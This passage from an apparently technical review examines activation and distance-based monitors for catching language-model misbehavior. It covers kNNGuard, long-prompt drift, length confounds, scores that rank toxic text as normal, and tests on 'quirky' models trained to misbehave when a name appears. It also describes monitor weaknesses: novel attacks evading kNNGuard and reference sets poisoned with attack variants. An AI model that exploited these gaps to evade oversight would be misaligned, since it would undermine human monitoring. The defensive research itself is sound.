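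kNNGuard is nonparametric, but it is a known-bad detector. The unsafe labels determine both the layer weights and the votes, and the score measures which class the neighbors belong to instead of how far away they are. Suppose 10 of a prompt's 13 neighbors are safe and all 13 are at a distance of 0.1. The layer's score is 3/13, or 0.23. If all 13 were at a distance of 0.9, the score would still be 0.23, because multiplying every distance by the same number cancels out of a weighted average. A nearest-neighbor novelty score would rise ninefold. A completely new kind of attack can therefore pass kNNGuard if the examples it happens to be least far from are mostly safe.

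Mindgard, an AI security company, developed the kNNGuard method with Lancaster University. Its account of the method, *kNNGuard* (2026), reports tests in six domains. kNNGuard had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87.4%, and its false positive and miss rates added up to 26.3%. Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1, a fine-tuned guard model, had an average F1 of 82.7% and a combined error rate of 44.2%. kNNGuard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt, and the fine-tuned model took 126. The averages are not fully comparable because the competing guards ran only on the domains relevant to them.

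kNNGuard did best at keeping a service on topic, with F1 scores of 99.1% for coding instructions, 99.3% for code outputs and 95.3% for medical prompts. The other three domains were general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. If 87.4% is a plain average over all six, these three averaged only about 77%. Fifty examples can describe a medical chatbot's subject fairly completely, but they cover only a small part of what an attacker might write.

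A bank is also quick to change. Mindgard built one from 100 examples in 7.95 seconds. Building one from 13,854 examples took 6.89 minutes, compared with 6.97 hours for fine-tuning the same model.

### Long prompts and short reference examples

A reference set can cover the right topics and still fail because its examples are the wrong length. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) built reference banks from prompts of at most 256 tokens and tested them on short, medium (257 to 1,000 tokens) and long prompts, the longest with 6,459 tokens. The tests used Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, and the tasks were to detect harmful content in the Aegis-2.0 dataset and hallucinations in HaluBench. Each HaluBench input contains a passage, a question and an answer, and the guardrail has to decide whether the passage supports the answer.

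Averaged over the two models, the activation score's AUROC on harmful content fell from 0.742 for short prompts to 0.554 for long ones. On hallucinations it fell from 0.994 to 0.556, which is close to chance. Ronchetti gives three causes:

- **Drift with length.** The last token's activation shifts as the model processes more text, an effect that Ronchetti takes from Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. A long prompt therefore lands far from every short example, safe or unsafe.
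- **Truncation.** The sentence-embedding model reads only the first 256 tokens. In HaluBench the question and answer follow the passage, so the model never sees them in any of the long inputs or in more than 60% of the medium ones.
- **Dilution.** One vector has to represent thousands of tokens, and a single harmful or false sentence may change it very little.

The evidence for drift is strong, but length may not be the only cause. On HaluBench with Qwen, the average safe test input had a cosine similarity to the bank's safe average of 0.840 when the inputs were short, 0.179 when they were medium and 0.255 when they were long. If length alone explained the drift, the long inputs should have been the least similar. HaluBench combines six datasets, but the short bank came from only one, so part of the shift may reflect a change in the kind of passage.

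Truncation explains less than the other two causes. It cannot affect the activation score, which comes from the full prompt. The embedding score on HaluBench stayed near chance at every length, even without truncation. On harmful content, truncation had little effect because the harmful topic was usually present throughout the prompt.

Ronchetti tried several repairs. One used a mixed bank of 25 short and 25 long examples per class. Another used two banks of 50 examples per class, one with short examples and one with long, and used the long bank for any prompt over 256 tokens. A third, windowed scoring, also read the activations at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores. The table gives the activation score's AUROC, averaged over the two models.

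| Bank | Harmful, medium | Harmful, long | Hallucination, medium | Hallucination, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.682 | 0.554 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Mixed lengths | 0.716 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.570 |
| Separate banks | 0.782 | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.607 |
| Separate banks and windows | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.632 | 0.562 |

On harmful content, separate banks and windows each clearly improved results. The mixed bank helped with long prompts but hurt on short ones, where the AUROC of the combined activation and embedding score fell from 0.810 to 0.791 on Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 on Gemma. Ronchetti's explanation is that pooling short and long activations blurs the standardization. The mixed bank also had only half as many short examples, which could explain some of the drop.

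Windows could not help with hallucinations, because the answer comes at the end and the earlier readings precede it. On medium inputs, separate banks did worse than the original short bank. The long bank contained only examples above 512 tokens, so inputs of 257 to 512 tokens had no examples of their own length. Ronchetti recommends separate banks as the default, but these results support that only if the banks leave no gap in the lengths they cover.

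On long harmful prompts, the original sentence-embedding model outperformed the activations. With separate banks, it had an AUROC of 0.894 on its own, compared with 0.886 for the combined score and 0.828 for activations with windows. A builder should run this comparison, which takes little compute, before assuming that the monitored model's internal states add anything.

A length mismatch would harm a novelty score more than it harms kNNGuard. As the HaluBench inputs became longer, the average cosine distance to the 13 nearest examples rose from 0.706 to 0.869 on Qwen and from 0.676 to 0.842 on Gemma. This rise largely cancels out in kNNGuard's vote, but in a novelty score it counts directly as evidence of misbehavior, so users with long documents would trigger most of the false alarms.

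### Size and coverage

Covering every kind of normal use usually matters more than having many examples. Ganguly and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with just 1,000 safe examples, and Sun and colleagues lost almost no performance when they kept only 1% of their reference images.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) separates the two effects for a detector that fits a single direction in activation space to ten labeled pairs of examples. Over 50 random draws of the ten pairs, the AUROC had an average standard deviation of only 0.014. When the calibration data left out a whole distribution, the average AUROC on that distribution was 0.728, compared with about 0.95 for calibration within a domain. Unlike a distance score, this detector learns from labels, but there is at least as much reason to expect a distance score to fail on a kind of input missing from its reference set.

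Random sampling easily misses small groups. If a group produces a share p of the traffic, the probability that a random set of n conversations includes none from the group is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group with 0.1% of the traffic, this probability is 37% for a set of 1,000 and 0.7% for a set of 5,000. Nearest-neighbor distance with k = 20 needs at least 20 conversations from the group, and a random sample needs about 20,000 conversations to include that many on average.

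A low overall false positive rate can hide a very high rate for a small group, such as people who write in an uncommon language, use a screen reader's formatting or work in an unusual profession. If a monitor wrongly flags every conversation from a group that produces 0.5% of the traffic, and about 0.5% of everyone else's, its overall rate is only about 1%, but about half of its false alarms fall on that group. A builder can detect this only by measuring the rate for each group separately.

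The obvious remedy is to add examples from small groups, but making all groups equal can overcorrect. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) used reference recordings split 99% to 1% between two domains to choose among embedding models. Giving both domains equal weight led to worse choices than using the actual proportions, even for the rare domain. This result concerns choosing a model, not filling a reference set, but it is a reason to test a rebalanced set before adopting it.

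### Undetected bad examples

Any large sample of traffic probably contains some misbehavior. If one conversation in 1,000 is bad, a reference set of 100,000 contains about 100 bad ones. How much damage they do depends on the score and on how similar they are to one another.

Suppose a reference set of 100,000 activations includes several variants of one attack. Ordinary conversations are about 1 unit from their 20th-nearest neighbor. The variants are 0.5 units from one another and about 4 units from the nearest ordinary conversation. They differ from ordinary conversations along a single direction. Ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 in that direction, so the variants are 20 standard deviations from the ordinary mean. The table shows how a new variant scores.

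| Stored variants | Share of the set | Distance to 20th neighbor | Squared Mahalanobis distance along the attack direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 400 |
| 19 | 0.019% | 4 | 372 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.5 | 370 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 132 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.5 | 43 |

Nearest-neighbor distance is unaffected until the number of attack variants reaches k. Then it fails completely, and the attack looks more normal than ordinary traffic. A larger k raises this threshold but causes more false alarms for small benign groups.

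Mahalanobis distance weakens gradually, because the stored attacks shift the mean toward themselves and inflate the variance along their direction. If the activations have 1,000 dimensions, random variation in the other directions gives the total squared distance a standard deviation of about 45. A contribution of 400 is easy to detect, 132 is marginal, and 43 is too small to distinguish from that variation. A more extreme attack would not be much easier to detect, because when the same attack makes up a share ε of the reference set, its squared distance along that direction can't exceed about (1 − ε)/ε, which is 49 when ε is 2%.

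If the 2,000 bad examples were instead all different, few new attacks would have 20 close neighbors in the reference set, so nearest-neighbor distance would lose little accuracy. The added variance would also be spread over many directions.

Experiments in other fields also found that contaminated training data harms detection. Goodge et al. (2022), in *ARES*, tested an image anomaly detector that compares each input with its neighbors in the training set. Detection worsened as they added anomalies to that set, but using more neighbors made the method more robust. For network traffic, *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) found that attacks in the training data distorted a Gaussian mixture detector and pushed normal samples into low-density regions. Contamination can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed attacks.

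#### Coverage against purity

Efforts to cover rare uses can make contamination worse. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors that look for defects in photographs of manufactured products by comparing small patches with stored normal ones. They made 5% of the training images defective and kept 1% of all patches as the reference set. One common selection method repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already chosen, to cover as much variety as possible. This method made defective patches 16 to 41 times as common in the reference set as in the training data. Random selection kept them at their original share.

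The selection method cannot distinguish a rare normal patch from a defective one. A builder who reduces a month of conversations to the 1,000 most varied would face the same problem, because bad conversations are often unusual.

Chae and colleagues then cleaned the training data without labels. They drew 20 random subsets of the images and scored each image by how poorly the subsets that excluded it could reproduce its patches. Keeping only the lowest-scoring half of the images removed nearly all defective patches from the reference set. Average precision in locating defects rose in all 12 overall comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.3 points on average depending on the dataset and model.

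Filtering less strictly produced a better reference set. Keeping 80% of the images instead of 50% improved precision in all 12 comparisons, although it let more defective patches through in 11 of them. On training data with no defects, keeping only half the images reduced precision by 0.9 points. The strict filter probably discarded useful rare examples along with the defects, but that can't be the full explanation, because drawing patches from more of the normal images did not improve the results by itself.

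This is a reason not to delete every high-scoring conversation from the reference set. The highest-scoring conversations include both the worst contamination and the rare benign uses that are most important to keep, and a reviewer can tell them apart by reading them.

### Assembling and maintaining the set

The following procedure suits a novelty monitor on a service that already has traffic. Several steps also apply to a two-class bank.

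1. **Define the scope.** Write down the model version, system prompts, tools, languages, tasks and conversation lengths that the set should cover. If the service has two very different uses, such as chat and long agent sessions, build a set for each, with no gap in length between them.
2. **Sample, then fill gaps.** Draw conversations at random and count how many fall into each language, task and length range. Add examples to any group that has fewer than k. Remove near-duplicates first, because 20 copies of one user's request can make that request look normal.
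3. **Split by source.** Set aside separate data for choosing the threshold and for testing. Conversations from the same user, or about the same document, should stay in the same part. Ronchetti did this with HaluBench by excluding from the tests every example that shared a passage or question with a bank.
4. **Review two samples.** A random sample gives an estimate of contamination. If reviewers read 300 conversations and find no bad ones, the true share could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the other sample, score each conversation against a reference set that excludes it and read those with the highest scores. Remove what is bad and keep what is merely strange.
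5. **Redraw the set.** *Conf-Guard* (2026), which describes a detector for jailbreaks spread over several turns, repeated its random split into reference and test data with ten seeds and found that the results barely changed. A builder should do the same and check whether individual alarms change as well as the average. Leaving out one group at a time then shows how the monitor would treat a group that nobody thought to include.
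6. **Save a version.** Record the conversations, the reviewers' decisions, the layer, the token positions, the normalization, k, and any fitted mean and covariance. Keep the text as well as the activations where privacy rules allow it, because a model update changes the activations and the builder will need to compute them again.
7. **Extend the set in reviewed batches.** Harmless alarms are good candidates, and a few can be enough. Feng and colleagues removed most false alarms on Swahili conversations by adding 20 examples. Before adopting a new version, score a fixed collection of known bad conversations with the old and new sets. If their scores fall, the batch has made misbehavior look more normal. This can happen by accident, or because a user has submitted a series of harmless requests that move gradually toward a harmful one.

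## Checking that the score ranks misbehavior as unusual

After choosing a score, the activations and a reference set, a builder needs to test the monitor on inputs labeled benign or bad. A good result can mislead if the two groups also differ in length, topic or source, because the score may respond to that difference instead of the misbehavior. Checking only whether a classifier trained on the labels separates the two groups can also mislead, because a distance computed from the same activations may still rank the bad inputs as more normal than the benign ones.

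### Length as a hidden clue

If a test has 100 benign prompts, 80 of them short, and 100 bad prompts, 80 of them long, a score that measures only length will have an AUROC of 0.80. It ranks the bad prompt higher in 64% of pairs and ties in another 32%, and each tie counts as half.

Length matching removes this clue. The tester keeps 20 short and 20 long prompts from each group, and the AUROC of the length score falls to 0.50. But the test now uses only 80 of the 200 prompts and covers only lengths that both groups share.

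Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, applied length matching to four tasks: finding toxic messages to a chatbot (ToxicChat), jailbreak prompts, hateful tweets (HateSpeech) and spam text messages. In each task, 200 to 250 normal texts served as the reference set. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and the score worked as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and compute nine numbers that summarize how its activations change from layer to layer. Most of them measure changes in the activations' direction or in how much they vary between tokens. Two compare the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.
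2. Standardize the nine numbers and fit a mean and covariance, using only the reference texts.
3. Use the Mahalanobis distance from the mean as the score, with a larger distance always counting as more anomalous.

Saghir chose the nine numbers from 21 candidates using labels, then retested them unchanged on held-out texts. To match lengths, he divided the texts into up to ten bins by token count, drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin that had both, and averaged the AUROC over five random draws.

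The table compares this trajectory distance with a score that Saghir adapted from D²HScore, a method for detecting hallucinations. The adapted score combines the spread of token activations within a layer and the distance they move between layers. The table's figures come from the data used to choose the nine numbers.

| Task | Adapted D²HScore, all texts | Adapted D²HScore, matched | Trajectory distance, all texts | Trajectory distance, matched |
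|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Jailbreak | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| HateSpeech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

The adapted D²HScore was little better than chance at separating spam from normal messages of similar length. Its overall AUROC on spam was 0.919, but the spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as the normal ones. These results don't show how well the original D²HScore works, because it is computed from a model's responses instead of its prompts.

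Length can also hide a real signal. Another score, which measures how unevenly a text's distance from the reference set changes across layers, rose from 0.528 to 0.805 on spam after matching for length. But the matched test kept only 30% of the spam dataset's messages, so part of any change may come from which texts remained. Distance-based monitors are especially vulnerable to length effects because activations drift as a prompt gets longer.

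### Scores that run backward

Matching did not help the trajectory distance on ToxicChat and HateSpeech, where its AUROC stayed below 0.5. Toxic and hateful texts still tended to be closer to the normal reference than other normal texts were.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this kind of reversal earlier, in image models, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained models to estimate the probability density of images and expected unfamiliar images to get low values. A model trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers, a kind of image it had not been trained on. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely, by about 3,300 bits over a whole image of 3,072 values.

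The reversal appeared in three families of models, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues explained that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the photographs' distribution. Making images grayer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood further.

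Later work offered other explanations. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* attributed the effect to simplicity, because its 2019 experiments found that simple images always got the highest likelihoods. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) distinguished a distribution's densest region from its typical set, where most samples fall. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the center, but nearly every sample lies about 32 units away. An input at the center would therefore be very unusual despite having the highest likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging likelihoods that are unusually high or low.

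Saghir's held-out tests show the same failure in a language model, along with evidence that the information needed to avoid it was available. He used labeled examples to train a linear classifier on the same nine numbers, then compared it with the distance on length-matched texts. In the irony test, ordinary tweets were the reference set and ironic tweets counted as anomalies.

| Task | Labeled classifier | Distance from the reference |
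|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.656 | 0.457 |
| HateSpeech | 0.644 | 0.444 |
| Irony | 0.614 | 0.435 |

The classifier is not strong, but unlike the distance, it ranks the groups in the right order. The distance's reversals are modest. For ToxicChat, with only 62 texts per class after matching, the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.374 to 0.540, which includes chance. The intervals for HateSpeech, irony and Civil Comments lie entirely below 0.5. Civil Comments is a collection of online comments that Saghir tested after fixing the method. The AUROC there was 0.467 with 872 texts per class. An earlier, smaller test on the same collection was inconclusive.

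Nearest-neighbor distance did not solve the problem. On irony, the average distance to the ten nearest references, computed from the same nine numbers, had an AUROC of 0.415. Saghir also tried a score closer to an ordinary activation monitor. This score averages the final layer's activations over all tokens and finds the ten nearest references by cosine distance. On held-out ToxicChat messages, its AUROC was 0.302, so a toxic message was scored as more normal than a non-toxic one in about 70% of comparisons.

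### Center and spread

The center of a group of bad inputs can be far from the reference mean even when most of the inputs are close to that mean. This is possible because of how squared distances average over a group.

Let μ be the reference mean and Σ the reference covariance, as before. A group of inputs has its own mean ν and its own covariance C. For each input x in the group, the deviation from the reference splits into two parts:

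x − μ = (x − ν) + (ν − μ)

Substituting this into the squared Mahalanobis distance gives one term for each part and a cross term, 2(x − ν)ᵀΣ⁻¹(ν − μ). Averaged over the group, x − ν is zero, so the cross term disappears:

average D² = (ν − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C)

The first term measures how far the group's center is from the reference mean. The second measures the group's spread around its own center, on the reference set's scale. If the coordinates are uncorrelated in the reference set, this spread is the group's variance divided by the reference variance, summed over all coordinates. The formula holds for any group with a finite mean and covariance, Gaussian or not.

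In this example, nine uncorrelated coordinates each have a variance of 1 in the reference set. New benign inputs have the same mean and variances, so their displacement is 0 and their spread is 9. The bad inputs are centered at a squared distance of 2 from the reference mean, but their variance is only 5/9 in each coordinate, so their spread is 5.

- Benign: 0 + 9 = 9
- Bad: 2 + 5 = 7

The bad group's center is farther from the reference mean, but its members are closer to that mean on average. If both groups are Gaussian, the AUROC is about 0.36. A threshold that flags 5% of the benign inputs would catch less than 1% of the bad ones, so flagging inputs at random would work better.

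Saghir calculated both terms for his held-out texts. The table gives the value for the anomalous group minus the value for the normal group.

| Task | Difference in displacement | Difference in spread | Difference in average D² | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| HateSpeech | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreak | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

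In all four tasks, the center of the anomalous texts was farther away than that of the normal texts. In two of them, the anomalous texts' tighter spread outweighed this extra distance and reversed the ranking. Saghir does not identify why toxic and hateful texts vary less, but one plausible reason is that "normal" covers every subject people write about, while a class like hate speech is defined by a single property. If so, misbehavior monitors are at risk of the same reversal, because a reference set of all acceptable behavior is about as varied as a class can be.

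#### Why averages don't settle the ranking

Saghir cautions that the average squared distance does not determine the AUROC, which depends on comparisons between individual bad and benign inputs. For example, suppose three benign inputs have squared distances of 1, 1 and 25, and three bad inputs have squared distances of 7 each. The one distant benign input raises the benign average to 9, above the bad average, but the bad input still scores higher in two thirds of the bad-benign pairs.

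He tested how spread affects the AUROC by moving the anomalous points toward or away from their own center until both groups had equal spread. This raised the AUROC from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat and from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech. On spam, where the anomalous group had been more spread out, it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. On Civil Comments, the toxic comments had the larger average squared distance after this adjustment, but the AUROC was still only 0.488.

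These experiments explain the reversal but can't repair a monitor, because moving the bad points requires knowing which ones are bad. Saghir also tried remedies that use only reference data. One gave high scores to texts whose distance was unusually small or unusually large. It raised the AUROC on Civil Comments from 0.468 to 0.502, which is still chance level, and lowered it on spam from 0.831 to 0.691. Another subtracted the reference mean from the nine numbers and scaled the result to unit length. This raised the AUROC on Civil Comments to 0.521, with an interval that still included chance.

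### Where distance worked

Distance scores were more reliable when the anomalous texts differed from the normal ones in subject or purpose. Besides the original four tasks, Saghir examined ten earlier sets of results with the trajectory distance. Five had AUROCs clearly above chance, including 0.711 for prompt injections and 0.792 for distinguishing categories of encyclopedia entries. The other five were not clearly above or below chance.

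Nearest-neighbor distance on final-layer activations detected changes of topic or user intent better than the trajectory distance did. When texts were matched by word count, it did better on all six datasets in this comparison.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbor, final layer | Trajectory distance |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.921 | 0.640 |
| AGNews | 0.904 | 0.681 |
| SNIPS | 0.806 | 0.509 |
| CLINC150 | 0.668 | 0.504 |
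| News-Categories | 0.638 | 0.510 |
| Banking77 | 0.573 | 0.529 |

In the AGNews test, the reference set was world news and the unfamiliar texts were about sports. Banking77 was harder because its familiar and unfamiliar requests were all about banking.

The jailbreak result is less certain than its AUROC suggests. The benign and jailbreak prompts originally came from different collections, so the score may have distinguished them by source. Also, only 18 held-out prompts per class remained after matching.

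These results are encouraging for a misbehavior monitor meant to notice when an accounting assistant suddenly receives requests for malware. They are less encouraging for one meant to catch a coding agent cheating on a task, since the subject stays the same. Saghir's evidence for both cases is indirect, because his models had at most 4 billion parameters and his labels describe texts that people wrote, not actions that a model took. But the pattern held across five models, with the AUROC on the same side of chance in 19 of 20 comparisons.

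### Trust The Typical

Trust The Typical (T3), by Ganguly and colleagues, has the best published results for flagging unsafe text by novelty alone. It applies the idea of the typical set to safe prompts, using a method that *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) introduced for images. Its inputs are sentence embeddings from three models, not the monitored model's activations.

T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbor in the reference set. It also draws a ball around every prompt being tested, reaching its k-th nearest neighbor among the other test prompts. Each embedding model then yields four features for a test prompt:

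- Precision is 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density counts how many reference balls contain the prompt, divided by a constant.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the test prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference prompt lies inside that ball, and 0 otherwise.

The three embedding models produce 12 features in all. To learn the features' normal values, T3 splits the safe prompts in half and treats one half as the test prompts. It then fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the features, and a new prompt gets a high score if its features are improbable. The results below use the support vector machine unless stated otherwise.

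#### Results and the question of source

T3 scored high on toxic and hateful text. It also had an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that violate workplace or coding policies, and it caught 95% of the violations with a false alarm rate below 1%. Its results on harmful requests were more mixed. The table compares T3 with plain distances on sentence embeddings.

| Harmful requests | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor | T3 |
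|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.425 | 0.958 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.224 | 0.379 | 0.759 |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0.450 | 0.580 |

Both plain distances ranked harmful requests as less unusual than safe ones on all four collections, and the reversal was much stronger than in most of Saghir's tests. This would happen if the harmful requests were tightly grouped amid a varied set of safe ones, but Ganguly and colleagues did not measure the spread of each group.

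T3 may have detected the source of the toxic text rather than its toxicity, because its safe prompts were instructions, while collections such as HatEval and OffensEval consist of social media posts. Scoring harmless posts from the same sites would show whether it did.

On Civil Comments, T3 had an AUROC of 0.968 when its safe examples were instructions. Saghir's distance score fell below chance when the reference was non-toxic comments from the same dataset. The comparison is rough, because the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the source of the safe examples. But only Saghir's test drew safe and toxic examples from the same source, so the score couldn't use a difference in source to separate them.

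The multilingual results have a similar gap. T3's AUROC stayed near 0.98 on toxic prompts in 14 languages, but the safe prompts came from a separate collection, OpenAssistant, so the test doesn't give a false positive rate for safe prompts in each language. On WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled either harmful or adversarial. A harmless request in the style of a jailbreak would therefore count as harmful, and flagging it would count as a correct detection. T3's AUROC on WildGuardMix was 0.888, and when it caught 95% of the prompts counted as harmful, it also flagged 37% of the safe ones.

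#### Features that depend on the batch

Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. Suppose k = 1 and a harmful prompt is 0.6 units from its nearest reference example. In a benchmark with thousands of similar harmful prompts, its nearest test neighbor might be 0.3 away. Its ball is then too small to contain any reference example, so coverage is 0 and the prompt looks anomalous. In live traffic, it might be the only such prompt in its batch, with its nearest test neighbor 0.8 away. Its ball then contains a reference example, so coverage is 1 and the prompt looks normal.

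This may explain how T3 succeeds where plain distance ranks harmful prompts as less unusual than harmless ones. With recall and coverage, a tight cluster of harmful prompts counts as a sign of anomaly, but only if the prompts arrive together. If a class of students all submitted the same harmless homework question, their prompts would also form a tight cluster and might set off alarms.

A safe prompt's expected recall also depends on batch size. Ganguly and colleagues prove that it equals k/n, where n is the number of test prompts. For k = 5, this is 0.025% in a batch of 20,000 but about 16% in a batch of 32. A detector that learned normal values from a large batch could therefore misjudge a small one.

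The batch-dependent features contribute much of T3's accuracy. In a comparison on four datasets, the full system raised false alarms on at most 1.6% of safe prompts while catching 95% of harmful ones. With only precision and density, which compare a prompt only with the reference set, the false-alarm rate was 21% to 35%. These higher rates are more relevant to a monitor that scores conversations one at a time.

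#### The over-refusal test

One test by Ganguly and colleagues partly addresses the concern about sources. It uses OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts as well as safe prompts that sound harmful and that models often refuse by mistake. Because both kinds come from one benchmark, a detector can't succeed merely by distinguishing instructions from social media posts.

T3 had an AUROC of 0.934. When set to catch 95% of the toxic prompts, it flagged 25% of the safe ones, or 22% with the Gaussian mixture. The guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 15%. T3 was therefore detecting more than where the text came from, although its false alarm rate was far higher than on the toxicity collections.

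However, the reference set for this test was 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench itself, so the result shows only that T3 can learn to accept suspicious-sounding prompts when it has thousands of examples of them. The AUROC of 0.580 on XSTest, where the reference set was ordinary instructions, suggests that a system built on ordinary instructions might still flag such prompts.

### Checks to run

A builder should report the AUROC before and after length matching, along with the number of examples that remain. As a control, the builder can also score the matched set by length alone, which should give an AUROC close to 0.5. For an agent, the number of steps and tool calls may need matching as well. If the two classes share only a narrow range of lengths, the matched result doesn't apply to conversations outside that range.

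Benign and bad examples should also come from the same source wherever possible, with the same system prompt, format and task. When the bad examples come from a public benchmark, the builder can add harmless requests written in the same style. Otherwise, the score may separate the two groups by a detail that always accompanies the misbehavior, such as a name in the prompt that the model was specially trained to misbehave on, without detecting the misbehavior itself.

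The evaluation needs a separate test group of benign but novel inputs, such as harmless requests in a new language, on a new topic or with an unfamiliar tool. If the AUROC is 0.95 for bad inputs against familiar benign ones but 0.50 against novel benign ones, the monitor detects novelty but cannot distinguish bad novel inputs from benign ones.

The direction of the score must be fixed before anyone looks at the test labels, because reversing a score changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A and so turns a failing 0.30 into a respectable 0.70. With 100 benign and 100 bad examples, picking the better direction after the fact gives a random score an average AUROC of about 0.53. Also picking the best of 30 independent random scores, as someone might when choosing a layer, raises that average to about 0.6.

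A builder with labeled validation examples can use them to choose the score's direction, but the monitor then depends on labels. Saghir found that directions chosen this way carried over to new texts in all four tasks, though the reversed score reached only 0.543 on ToxicChat. A live monitor also can't use one direction for spam and the opposite for hate speech, because the type of each input isn't known in advance.

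For the same reason, an evaluation should report results separately for each type of misbehavior. Saghir's distance score had an AUROC of 0.742 on spam but 0.444, which is below chance, on hate speech. Its average of 0.575 over his four held-out tasks wrongly suggests weak but general detection. The evaluation should also give the recall for each type at the false positive rate the service can accept, with an interval that reflects the number of examples. If the AUROC for a type is below chance, lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because the extra alarms would be mostly on benign inputs. Detecting that type requires different activations or a detector trained on labeled examples.

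## Testing detectors on models trained to behave anomalously

The labels in Saghir's tests described texts that people had written. A test closer to real misbehavior monitoring needs a model that behaves in two ways and a record of which way it behaved each time. Researchers create such a model by training the second behavior into it. Much of this work belongs to a field called mechanistic anomaly detection.

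### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, using only trusted examples in which the reasons were normal. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted examples, it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. In a new case, it predicts the same picture because a robber will replace the diamond with a fake. The model arrived at this prediction in a different way, although the output doesn't reveal the theft.

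Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) should flag a request that the model processes in an unusual way, even if the request looks ordinary. It should ignore a request that is merely unusual, such as one in an unfamiliar language that the model processes by its usual means. A detector that managed this would avoid a novelty score's two typical errors, which are raising false alarms on harmless new inputs and missing bad behavior that looks routine.

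In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of a "reason" that a program could check. Most experiments therefore use distance between activations instead, although this distance also varies with an input's topic and wording.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

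| Statement | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 14 = 26 | True | False |
| 12 + 14 = 36 | False | True |
| 12 + 14 = 27 | False | False |

In the last row, only the reason differs. Other tasks have rules that sometimes give the right answer, such as placing a city in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is above zero.

The detector's trusted set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each task. The detector is then tested on telling Bob's questions from Alice's among the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation in which people can check only the easy answers, but it also means that Alice's hard questions may look novel to the detector too.

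Mallen and colleagues made 96 quirky models, one per task from each of eight language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their detector did not use raw activations:

1. At every layer, train a probe on Alice's easy questions to predict the correct answer.
2. Run all the probes on a question, which gives one number per layer.
3. Fit a mean and covariance to these numbers for the trusted questions, and use the Mahalanobis distance as the score.

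The average AUROC over 11 tasks was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks but weaker, at 0.69 to 0.90, on the three tasks where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob. The twelfth task had no result because the answer to all its easy questions was "true".

These results are strong for a detector built without any examples of Bob. The probes probably helped by discarding most of an activation's information about topic and wording. But they required correct answers to the trusted questions, which a builder may not have for open-ended conversations.

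### The name in the prompt

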